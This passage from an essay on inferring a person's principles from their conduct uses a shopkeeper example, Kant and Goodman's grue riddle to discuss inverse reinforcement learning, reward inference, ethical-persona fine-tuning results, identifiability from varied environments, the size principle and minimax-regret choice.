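Vaccarino Bremner has a good reply to O'Neill's complaint about spectators. Someone who sees an incident as bullying rather than teasing already sees a reason to step in, so what he notices has begun to settle what he should do. The complaint also hardly affects a learner, which is a spectator trying to describe acts that have already happened.

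Herman's rules still can't be a learner's whole standard, because they concern what people ought to notice, and to understand someone a learner also needs to know what that person has learned to notice. A learner that described every shopkeeper in terms of these rules would misunderstand the one from the trading town, who has never thought about whether travellers can check his prices.

### Goodman's riddle

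The need for a standard also arises outside morality. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why past observations support some predictions and not others. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. By the same reasoning, our observations support the claim that all emeralds are grue, and hence the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

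Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if someone examines the thing before t, and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if someone examines the thing before t, and bleen otherwise.

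The same construction works for a shopkeeper's prices. A price is "fairflated" if it is fair and charged before t, or inflated and charged from t onward. A shopkeeper who has charged only fair prices before t has also charged only fairflated ones. A learner that attributes to him the maxim of charging fairflated prices will expect him to start cheating at t.

Goodman's own solution depends on how people have used words in the past. People have used "green" in a great many predictions about new cases, and have hardly ever used "grue". He called predicates like "green" *entrenched*, and proposed that when two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence, we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. Entrenchment depends on how often people have relied on the predicate, or on another that applies to the same things. New words can inherit entrenchment from older, related ones,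 so the rule doesn't exclude them.

Anscombe made the same demand of Kant's test. Goodman showed that a rule for generalising from instances gives contradictory predictions until someone says which predicates count. In both cases the rival descriptions are true of everything observed, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. To settle which descriptions count, Herman and Goodman both look to what a community has passed on.

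Their answers also share a weakness. A town that has always divided people into neighbours and strangers has well-entrenched predicates for stating a rule that allows sharp practice. This is a serious problem for a moralist, who wants a standard by which to criticise the town. It matters much less to a learner that is only trying to predict what the shopkeepers will do, since they probably act on the distinction they are used to drawing.

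### Normative assumptions

In machine learning, the corresponding standard is a *normative assumption*. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a learner needs one to separate a person's wants from his mistakes.

They express the need for one in terms of probability. How strongly a policy π supports a reward function R depends on

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners p, and P(p) is the probability the learner assigns to each. Without P(p), the left-hand side is undefined.

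Suppose there are only two kinds of planner, a competent one that does what the reward favours and a perverse one that does the opposite. A shopkeeper always charges the fair price, so he is either a competent planner who wants to be fair or a perverse one who wants to cheat. A learner that assumes 99 people in 100 are competent will conclude that the odds are 99 to 1 that he wants to be fair. A learner that assumes the two kinds are equally common will conclude that the odds are even. A thousand more fair sales won't change either result, because both explanations predict them all. Studying the shopkeeper's neighbours doesn't help either, since the same question arises about each of them.

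Few people doubt that most shopkeepers are competent in this sense, but other assumptions are harder to agree on. If a shopkeeper keeps giving credit to a family that never pays, he may be generous, or he may be bad at judging who will repay. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs a view about what counts as a mistake, which Herman's rules wouldn't provide. A learner following them would notice that the family is poor and that the shopkeeper is helping them, but couldn't tell from the rules whether he means to help.

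### Learning from people whose goals are known

Instead of writing such assumptions down, engineers can try to learn them from examples. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network on many tasks whose rewards they already know. For each task, the network gets some recordings of behaviour and a separate sample of situations with their true rewards. Training adjusts it to make this average error as small as possible:

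E[ (g(S, f(T₁, …, T_N)) − R(S))² ]

The T's are the recordings, which f condenses into a summary of the task. The function g uses that summary to predict the reward in a situation S, and R(S) is the true reward. The network learns only which behaviour tends to go with which goals, without being told how rational the demonstrators are.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 situations labelled with rewards. In one experiment the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the recorded arm only reached towards the goal, as if pointing. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress.

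In other experiments the arm reached for the wrong place, and in the most extreme case it reached for the mirror image of the goal. A learner that assumed the demonstrator was competent would have inferred the wrong goal. The new method still led to nearly optimal behaviour when the demonstrator's errors were consistent enough for a learner to work back from them to the goal. So labelled examples can rule out the explanation that the demonstrator wants the opposite of its true goal, which observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations could not do alone.

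The method needs many labels, particularly for harder tasks. When the demonstrator circled around the wrong place, 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each let the robot close half the distance if it only had to reach for something, but just 2 per cent if it had to pick up an object and place it. With the full training set, it closed 93 and 78 per cent respectively. When the labelled situations left gaps, the network sometimes inferred high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot then exploited these errors.

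Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predicted reward approaches the average of the rewards consistent with the behaviour, weighted by their probability. No learner can do better with the same behaviour, but that average may be far from what the demonstrator wants. Suppose the examples include 1,000 shopkeepers in busy towns, all of whom charge fair prices, and the researchers somehow know that 300 of them care about fairness and 700 about money. For another such shopkeeper, the best estimate is a 30 per cent probability that he is honest. If an honest man's reward gives 1 point for charging a traveller fairly and 0 for overcharging, and the other reward does the reverse, the average reward is 0.3 for charging fairly and 0.7 for overcharging. A machine that maximises this average will overcharge travellers, even though the shopkeeper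 it acts for may be honest.

The theorem also assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples. A programmer can guarantee this for a simulated arm, but it is harder to justify for people. Researchers usually know someone's goal only when they have assigned it, for instance by paying volunteers to collect points, and people may pursue assigned goals differently from their own. Researchers can test the method on volunteers whose goals they know and whose behaviour was not used in training. Good results would be evidence that the method works on people like those volunteers. Deciding whether a new shopkeeper is like them raises Goodman's question again. He may share their trade and age but, unlike them, be in debt, and the learner has to decide which of these descriptions to rely on.

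So this method still needs the normative assumption that the new demonstrator's behaviour reveals his goals in the same way as the labelled demonstrators' behaviour did. Observing him can't confirm this, because his goals are unknown. But this assumption is easier to defend than a complete theory of human error, and it resembles the one people make when they judge a stranger by their experience of others.

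### Four ethical outlooks in one small model

Before anyone shows a language model how to behave, it has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and this may give it its own standard of relevance. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, investigated a theory of this kind, the persona selection model. According to this theory, a language model learns to imitate many characters from that writing, and later training brings one of them out. They borrow Goodman's word "projectability" for how well the effects of training carry over to situations unlike the training. They suspect that an ethical outlook projects better if it is well represented in the writing the model learned from.

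The researchers began with Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model that is small by current standards, and trained it to be helpful without regard to safety. They also wrote four "constitutions", each a list of ten principles. Under the consequentialist constitution, only an act's results make it right or wrong. Under the deontological one, based on a simple version of Kant's ethics, duties hold whatever the results. The virtuous one draws on Aristotle's account of good character, and the subordinate one adapts his notorious description of the natural slave to an assistant that serves humanity.

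Del Pinal and colleagues made the training examples from harmful requests and the helpful model's answers to them. A larger model criticised and rewrote each answer according to one of the constitutions. When asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the helpful model had listed more than 35. All four constitutions led to refusals, but the reason given in the consequentialist refusal was that the plan would do more harm than good, and in the deontological one it was the co-worker's dignity and rights.

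Each constitution had three versions of the model, each with 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half refusals. The refusals covered many kinds of harm in the broad version, only harassment in the second, and only illegal acts in the third. Del Pinal and colleagues then gave the models 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the safety test and how often the models agreed with each outlook.

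| Constitution and refusals | Harmful answers | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful model) | 92.1 | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 7.8 | 13 | 82 | 72 | 43 |
| Consequentialist, harassment | 18.5 | 32 | 84 | 76 | 38 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts | 13.3 | 56 | 75 | 86 | 45 |
| Deontological, broad | 6.3 | 63 | 16 | 80 | 53 |
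| Deontological, harassment | 22.8 | 96 | 35 | 89 | 53 |
| Deontological, illegal acts | 10.2 | 94 | 60 | 96 | 55 |
| Virtuous, broad | 4.4 | 69 | 59 | 90 | 45 |
| Virtuous, harassment | 22.0 | 65 | 47 | 95 | 47 |
| Virtuous, illegal acts | 9.5 | 60 | 69 | 91 | 53 |
| Subordinate, broad | 15.8 | 30 | 25 | 42 | 33 |
| Subordinate, harassment | 35.8 | 79 | 60 | 89 | 68 |
| Subordinate, illegal acts | 19.4 | 73 | 72 | 94 | 63 |

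Even narrow training made the models much safer on subjects missing from their training examples. Del Pinal and colleagues had removed anything about chemical or biological weapons from the harassment examples, yet the models trained on them gave harmful answers to only 32 to 44 per cent of requests about such weapons, compared with 98 per cent for the helpful model. The models trained on illegal acts had seen no examples about misinformation, and they gave harmful answers to 13 to 29 per cent of requests on that subject, compared with 91 per cent for the helpful model.

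The virtuous constitution produced the safest model after broad training, and the consequentialist one did so after training on harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure projectability separately from ordinary safety. This is sensible, but they trained only one model for each combination of constitution and training, so a gap as small as 18.5 versus 22.0 per cent may be due to chance in the training. They also did not measure how well the original writing represents each outlook, so their explanation of the differences remains a conjecture.

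The questionnaire clearly separated the consequentialist and deontological models. Broad consequentialist training reduced agreement with deontology from 63 to 13 per cent, and broad deontological training reduced agreement with utilitarianism from 61 to 16. The results for the other two constitutions are less informative. The helpful model already agreed with 93 per cent of the statements about virtue, which left little room for an increase. The broad subordinate model mostly hedged, agreeing with a third of the statements about deference and disagreeing with only 5 per cent.

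Del Pinal and colleagues argue that training brought out distinct ethical characters rather than a generic well-behaved assistant. The models do differ in what they endorse, and they endorse general statements even though they were trained only on refusals to help with particular harms. But those refusals included reasons. One deontological example includes the statement that the rightness of our actions doesn't depend on whether they produce good outcomes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learner can discover a principle from conduct alone. Comparing these models with ones trained on the same refusals without the reasons would show how much the reasons contributed.

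The scores are also imprecise because the judging model's ratings sometimes depended on why a model agreed with a statement, not just whether it agreed. One consequentialist model's response was that it would try to perfect its character because virtues lead to good results, and this was counted as a rejection of virtue ethics. The same statement was counted as agreement when a deontological model's response accepted it for reasons of duty.

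Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model acts on the principle it endorses. A model can learn to recite a moral theory without the theory affecting what else it does. The safety test can't reveal this, because all four outlooks recommend refusing nearly everything in it. A better test would be a distinguishing situation, such as a request for help with a lie that would spare many people serious harm. A model that acts on consequentialist principles should help, and should become less willing as the harm gets smaller. A strictly deontological model should refuse however much is at stake. If both gave the same answer at every level of harm, each citing its own theory, we would have good reason to think the theories weren't determining what they did.

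## The view that varied demonstrations are enough

One could change what the learner watches instead of giving it a better standard beforehand. An honest shopkeeper and a prudent one behave alike in a busy town, but they may behave differently elsewhere. On this view, a learner that sees enough different situations can recover the principle from behaviour.

### Kant's philanthropist

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a man so sympathetic by nature that he delights in making others happy, with no thought of vanity or gain. Kant thinks the man's kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no moral worth, because it rests on an inclination that happens to do good, as a love of honour sometimes does. Kant then supposes that grief clouds the man's mind until other people's troubles no longer move him. He still has the means to help, so he tears himself out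 of his numbness and does so from duty alone.

While the man enjoyed helping, his conduct fitted both the maxim of helping because one ought to and the maxim of helping for pleasure. Once the pleasure is gone, the second maxim gives him no reason to help, so if he still helps, that counts against it. Kant treats self-preservation in the same way. Nearly everyone wants to live, so we can't infer from the care people take of their lives whether they act from duty. We have better evidence of duty when a man preserves his life even though he longs for death, because a wish to live can't explain what he does.

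Kant used these examples to show where moral worth lies, and he stipulated the motives. Someone who treated the philanthropist's grief as an experiment would have to make sure nothing had replaced the lost sympathy. A grieving man may go on visiting the poor from habit, or because it takes his mind off his loss. His conduct after the loss also doesn't show what he acted on before it. He may have helped for pleasure for twenty years and thought of duty only when the pleasure stopped. Kant's account allows for this, since he says the man's kindness first acquires moral worth after the grief.

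A sale to a lone traveller tests the shopkeeper as grief tests the philanthropist, by removing other motives, in this case the hope of repeat custom and the fear of being caught. If he charges the traveller a fair price, that counts against the maxims of custom and detection together. If he overcharges, a sale on his last day of trading can show which of those two he acts on, because he can no longer hope for repeat custom but could still be caught. Two well-chosen sales are therefore enough to tell the three maxims apart, which a thousand sales to regular customers would not do.

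Such a sale is hard to arrange because the learner's presence can affect the price. A shopkeeper who acts on the maxim of detection charges fairly whenever someone might catch him overcharging, and a learner standing by the counter might catch him. The learner would have to watch unseen or question the traveller afterwards, and the shopkeeper must not suspect that the traveller is an inspector in disguise. If the learner also wants to rule out fondness for customers, a motive Kant dismissed, the traveller must be disagreeable too.

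### A learner that designs the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how far this method can go in principle. The learner places an agent in one environment after another and observes the agent's whole policy in each. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state it arrives in.

They distinguish two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity exists between reward functions that lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, because they differ only in scale or by a constant. *Experimental* ambiguity exists between reward functions that agree in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. The shaped reward at the fork in the road is an example of experimental ambiguity, since it matched the agent's behaviour until someone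 rerouted the roads.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner with a free choice of environments can remove experimental ambiguity quickly. Let d be the number of states. Let ε be the largest error the learner will accept in the reward of any state, on a scale where the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1. The number of environments it needs grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). The procedure is:

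1. Find the best state. Group the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs together, because a policy includes a choice for every state. Keep the winners, pair them up and repeat.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. Place the remaining states on the scale. In each, offer the agent a choice between staying for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α, or to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, the state is worth at most 1 − α, and if it stays, at least 1 − α. Choose the next α halfway along the range that is left, and repeat.

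With 1,000 states and an ε of 0.01, finding the best state takes 10 environments, finding the worst takes another 10, and placing the rest takes 7. A million states would need only 47 environments in total.

To use the procedure on the shopkeeper, the learner would have to include the shopkeeper's conduct in the states, because honesty concerns what he does. Suppose he would most like to be rich and honest, and least like to be poor and crooked. The learner offers him a choice between remaining poor and honest for ever and a gamble between those extremes. If he is indifferent when the chance of the worst outcome is 30 per cent, being poor and honest is worth 0.7 to him. The learner then repeats this for being rich and crooked, and compares the two values. Nobody could offer a real shopkeeper such gambles, and Amin and Singh agree that an experimenter with that much power is unrealistic.

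They therefore also consider a learner that can only put up walls in a maze. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, and sometimes passes a square y on the way. It may care only about x, or it may also like y a little. A maze with different walls shows that it does like y, and another shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. If its discount factor were 0.8, seven extra steps would reduce the value of x to 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, so y would have to be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

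In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method Amin and Singh tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points. They recommend choosing each new maze to maximise the number of remaining reward functions it is certain to exclude. They prove that the number of mazes this rule needs is within a logarithmic factor of the number needed by the best possible plan.

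### A learner that takes situations as they come

Most learners have less control than this. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that works for one person through a series of tasks. The learner knows the reward for each task, but the person also has wants that never change. A car might earn a reward for parking between two others, but its owner also wants it to be courteous and not box them in. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε.

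If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure these wants by varying the task reward. In the shop, it would offer a bonus for overcharging and adjust the sum to find the smallest one for which the shopkeeper would overcharge. The theorem assumes that his wants lie within a known range. A shopkeeper who acts from duty as Kant understands it would refuse every bonus, so the search would end at the top of the range, and the learner would wrongly treat that value as the price of his honesty.

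If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never find out what the person wants, but Amin and colleagues can still limit its mistakes. It keeps track of the region of reward functions that remain possible and acts on the one at the centre. Each correction cuts away the half of the region that conflicts with it. If the person's wants consist of d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

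mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For 10 unknown numbers and an ε of 0.1, that is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also show that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d, so losing control over the tasks has a real cost.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. An apprentice could serve local customers faultlessly for ten years and then cheat the first traveller, because nothing had shown him how his master would treat one. If 1 customer in 500 is a lone traveller, an apprentice who watches 100 sales has an 18 per cent chance of seeing one served.

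### How different two environments must be

Another approach compares demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments. Cao and colleagues showed that two such demonstrators can reveal that reward, up to a constant, if their environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues then turned this into a condition that a computer can easily check, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

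The demonstrators are noisily rational, so each one's policy leaves the learner with one unknown number per state, the value v(s) of being there. If both have the reward function r, then for every state and action

r(s, a) = λ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − β₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − β₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

where the subscripts refer to the two demonstrators and their environments. In a shop with 10 states and 2 prices, this gives 20 equations in 20 unknowns. They always leave at least one combination of unknowns free, since adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's behaviour. The learner can identify the reward up to that constant exactly when the equations fix everything else. In the language of linear algebra, the matrix of coefficients must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

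Watching the agent at the fork in the road before and after the rerouting rules out the misleading shaped reward, but it doesn't quite meet this condition. Adding 5 points to both actions at the fork still wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, because it leaves at once on either layout and never comes back. Watching it on a third layout, where going left keeps it at the fork, would settle how much reward it gets for being there.

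Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them met the condition. Real environments have more structure, which can make them less informative. If the state includes something that the demonstrators can't influence, such as the weather, no number of demonstrators can reveal the reward. For example, a learner could never discover whether a shopkeeper enjoys the rain, because nothing he does changes how much it rains.

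This ignorance is often harmless. In a simulated grid with 400 states and changing winds, the learner gained no further information from observing more than four demonstrators. The rewards it recovered were still wrong, but they led to the best behaviour under winds it had never seen. Similarly, the shopkeeper's feelings about rain would matter only if he could choose between a wet town and a dry one.

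Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm deciding how much to invest. The rank was 552, but identifying the reward required 799, and no number of extra demonstrators could have made it identifiable. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly.

The method also works only if the demonstrators have the same wants, which is doubtful for people. A market town and a port, for example, may attract shopkeepers with different wants. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single demonstrator while his environment changes, but then his wants must stay fixed. Grief might change what a philanthropist cares about as well as what he enjoys.

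### Learning from a few examples

A learner can sometimes choose between two rules even though both fit every example it has seen. Suppose a master tells his apprentice on three occasions that it was wrong to overcharge a particular customer, and none of these customers could check the price. The shop has 8 kinds of customer, and 4 of them can't check prices. The narrow rule is not to overcharge those 4 kinds, and the broad rule is not to overcharge anyone.

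If the master picks his examples at random from the cases his rule covers, each has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. The probability of all three is therefore 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/512 under the broad one, which favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who secretly picks one of several dice, with between 6 and 10 sides, and rolls a number below 6 twelve times in a row. Any of the dice could produce this result, but it is about 460 times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

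The calculation depends on how the examples are selected. If the master had commented on the first three customers of the morning, who happened to be children, the two rules would have predicted the same comments and the odds would not have changed.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, use the size principle to explain why people often think it worse to do harm than to allow it. A rule against causing an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it. If all the violations people hear about are acts, the size principle favours the narrower rule. In their experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other acts and outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome. To learn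 the broader rule, they needed to see an omission among the violations.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred the narrower rule from a single example. The size principle alone can't easily explain this, since one example favours a rule by only 2 to 1 if its rival covers twice as many cases. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people already expect rules to concern acts, because most of the rules they have learned do. Following Goodman, they call such an expectation about what rules are generally like an *overhypothesis*. In their experiments, people who had just learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule that way than people who had learned three rules against causing an outcome, or only one rule against allowing an outcome. So varied evidence can shape a learner's prior too,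 at least when someone tells the learner which cases break the rules.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. Most participants saw an island divided between two invented peoples, with about 35 per cent of each wearing ribbons. A video pointed out four ribbon wearers, all from the same people, who were breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other people was breaking it too. If the violations were a random sample, the size principle would favour a rule for the violators' people only over a rule for both peoples, and more strongly the smaller the violators' people was. The odds in this table assume that both rules were equally likely at the start and that each violation was an independent random draw.

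| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Odds for a rule covering that group only | Participants who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

People's judgements moved in the predicted direction but were far less extreme than the odds. Partington and colleagues infer a bias towards rules that include everyone. Participants may also have doubted that the four examples in the video were picked at random, which would have weakened their inference from the examples. Children aged seven and eight also responded to the size of the group, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone.

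A rational reading of the examples can still produce a bad moral rule. The apprentice who follows the size principle will conclude that he may overcharge anyone who can read the slate, although his master may have mentioned only the worst cases. *Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule this way is not the same as understanding its purpose. Someone who asks why a law lets only men vote will struggle to find a purpose that applies to men and not to women, and can then correct the law. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and missed apologies, so a theory of moral learning must explain both broad and narrow rules.

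### Demonstrations meant to teach

People behave differently when they are showing someone how to do a task. Suppose a master weighs out exactly a pound of sugar. His rule may be to give exact weight, or to give at least full weight, in which case he adds an extra pinch half the time. An apprentice who thinks the two rules equally likely, and sees one exact pound weighed out in ordinary trade, should give the exact-weight rule a probability of 2/3.

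Suppose the master is teaching, and chooses what to show in proportion to the probability an ordinary observer would then give his rule. An extra pinch would make the observer certain of the rule of full weight, while an exact pound would make its probability 1/3. A master with this rule will therefore add the pinch three times in four. An exact pound from a teacher raises the probability of the rule of exact weight to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80 per cent. The apprentice can infer more than the ordinary observer from the same act because he can also consider what the master would have done if he had meant something else.

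Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, built a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration. In two experiments, people changed their behaviour as the model predicted when they were teaching a task rather than just performing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning learned more from the teaching behaviour than from ordinary performance, even though it does not account for the intention to teach.

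A learner gains more by reasoning about the teacher's choices only if it knows that the demonstrator is teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that a pause, a repetition or an exaggerated movement conveys extra information only when both sides understand that it is meant to. An apprentice who mistakes an ordinary sale for a lesson will infer too much from it. In the sugar example, his confidence will be 80 per cent when it should be 67 per cent.

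Demonstrations and explanations also have different weaknesses. In the cooperative game in *Show or Tell?* (2020), differences in how teacher and learner perceived the situation hurt explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions. If a master tells his apprentice "don't overcharge people who can't check", the apprentice may not recognise which customers those are. If the master instead serves one of them fairly, the apprentice can copy him but may not see why this customer mattered.

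Even a willing teacher needs situations that can reveal the principle behind his behaviour. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from 2016, a person and a machine act in the same environment, and the person can help the machine learn what he or she wants. Amin and colleagues point out that the framework considers only one environment, so the ambiguity about rewards remains. A shopkeeper may want his apprentice to know that he is honest and not just prudent, but he can't show this through his prices while every customer is a regular who knows what things cost.

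### Exceptions that no demonstration excludes

All the guarantees about rewards assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns wants into choices. Amin and Singh's agent never makes a mistake, and Rolland and colleagues' demonstrators are noisily rational or follow a similar model. Without some such assumption, extra environments don't solve the problem of unknown planners. The guarantees also assume a complete list of states or features. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a sale produce more than a million states, but even a list that long might omit the fact the shopkeeper cares about.

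No finite set of demonstrations can exclude every maxim with an added exception. Suppose sales can differ in 20 yes-or-no respects, and a learner watches 100,000 sales, each with a different combination. The shopkeeper charges fairly every time. He may be honest without exception, or he may be honest except in one of the 948,576 kinds of situation that have not yet come up. Each of these maxims fits the record as well as honesty does. Watching more sales would rule out some exceptions, but the learner can always add another fact to the description, which creates new possible exceptions.

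Defenders of the view can reply that a learner needs to separate only the hypotheses it takes seriously. Nobody checks whether a grocer cheats customers who have dreamt of herons, and ignoring that possibility rarely does harm. When the list of serious hypotheses is short, a few well-chosen situations are more informative than years of ordinary trade. If the learner takes 1,000 maxims seriously and the demonstrator consistently follows one of them, 10 situations could be enough, provided each one rules out half of the remaining maxims. Even if each situation ruled out only one maxim, 999 would be enough.

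This reply is probably right about how people learn from one another, but it relies on more than demonstrations. Someone has to decide which exceptions are worth testing, which requires a standard of relevance. The learner also needs the list of possible exceptions before it can design the experiments. It would not think to send a lone traveller into the shop unless it already suspected that the shopkeeper might be honest only with people who come back.

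Varied demonstrations do give the learner a partial check on its list of maxims. Suppose the shopkeeper charges the lone traveller fairly but overcharges a rich regular customer who knows the right price, with an inspector looking on. The second sale conflicts with honesty, custom and detection. Unless the learner dismisses it as a mistake, it now knows that its list lacked the right maxim, and it might wonder whether he sets his prices by what people can afford. In a town with no rich customers, the maxim of honesty would have kept fitting everything he did.

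## The view that an exact answer is not needed

On this view, a learner doesn't have to reduce its list of principles to one, as long as it can find conduct that is acceptable under all of them. An apprentice can often serve a customer well without knowing his master's maxim. In a busy market, the maxims of honesty, custom and detection all lead to the fair price, so he can charge it without deciding between them. Even where the maxims disagree, one act may be acceptable under all of them. On the shop's last day of trading, a master who has priced fairly only to keep his customers would lose a couple of coins if the apprentice charged the fair price, whereas an honest master would object strongly to an inflated one.

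### Legality and morality

Kant's ethics has a similar idea. An act has *legality* if it conforms to duty, and *morality* if the agent also does it from duty. If a shopkeeper charges a fair price only to win repeat custom, the sale has legality but not morality.

In *The Science of Right*, Kant holds that legality is all that others may demand of us as a matter of right. I may be indifferent to your freedom, or even wish to infringe it, so long as my outward acts don't infringe it. A creditor with a right to repayment may compel the debtor to pay, whatever the debtor feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* lists Kant's three conditions for enforceable duties. The act must affect other people, it must bear on their choices and not merely their wishes, and the demand must not depend on anyone's particular ends. A customer who has paid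 for a pound of sugar can therefore demand sixteen ounces, but she can't demand that the shopkeeper act out of respect for her. It is less clear that she can demand a fair price, since Kant's only test of a trade is whether both sides freely agreed to it.

Conformity of this kind gives no assurance about new situations. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls it "contingent and precarious", because a motive other than morality will sometimes produce lawful acts but more often unlawful ones. "More often" seems too strong for a shopkeeper in a busy town, whose self-interest may keep him honest for life, but an observer still can't assume that he would behave as well elsewhere. Kant's own example is a man who keeps his promises because he worries about the consequences of breaking them. He has to work out the likely effects each time, whereas someone truthful from duty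 finds his reason in the act itself. Even a thousand promises kept from prudence are therefore good evidence only about promises he would be worse off for breaking.

*Morality, Legality, and Luck* (2025) explains the difference by distinguishing two levels of maxim. Each person has a fundamental maxim that puts either duty or self-interest first, and adopts more specific maxims to suit the circumstances. Someone who puts duty first will reject any specific maxim that fails the universal law test, so his acts conform to duty wherever he goes. Someone who puts self-interest first may adopt a permissible maxim in one town and a wrongful one in the next, depending on luck.

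A state can make conformity more dependable without changing anyone's motives. Suppose selling short weight earns a shopkeeper 2 extra coins and inspectors catch one case in ten. Any fine above 20 coins makes giving full weight more profitable. Honest and greedy shopkeepers will then act alike, and the state need not find out which are which. *Morality, Legality, and Luck* argues that this involves no moral failing, because there is no duty to act from duty. That reading is disputable, since Kant writes in *The Science of Right* that ethics, unlike law, obliges a person to make the fulfilment of right his maxim. In any case, the fines protect customers only where inspectors might catch the offence.

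### Choosing for the worst case

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have a formal version of this approach. The learner collects every reward function that fits the data, which they call the feasible set, F. For each policy π and each reward r in the set, it works out the regret, which is how far π falls short of the best policy for r. It then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

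π* = argmin over π of max over r in F of [ V_r(best policy for r) − V_r(π) ]

Here V_r(π) is the expected total reward, under r, from following π in the place where the learner will act, which may differ from the place where it watched the demonstrator.

Suppose an apprentice has seen only sales to regular customers. Two rewards fit those sales, one for honest dealing and one for money. A lone traveller then comes in for sugar. The apprentice can sell plain sugar at the fair price, sell it at an inflated price, or recommend the finest sugar in the shop at its proper price. The finest sugar brings in more money than the plain, though an honest master would slightly prefer not to recommend it.

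| Policy | Score if the master wants honesty | Score if he wants money | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sugar, fair price | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Plain sugar, inflated price | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Finest sugar, proper price | 9 | 7 | 3 |

An apprentice who guessed at one reward and acted on it could fall 6 or 10 points short. Recommending the finest sugar never falls more than 3 points short, though it isn't the best policy under either reward. The rule ignores how likely each reward is. An apprentice who minimised his average regret instead would overcharge the traveller if he thought the chance that his master wanted honesty was below 25 per cent.

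The rule requires the two rewards to be on comparable scales. If someone multiplied the money scores by 10, the largest regrets would be 60, 10 and 30, and the rule would choose the inflated price. A perfectly consistent demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine these scales, so the learner has to assume them.

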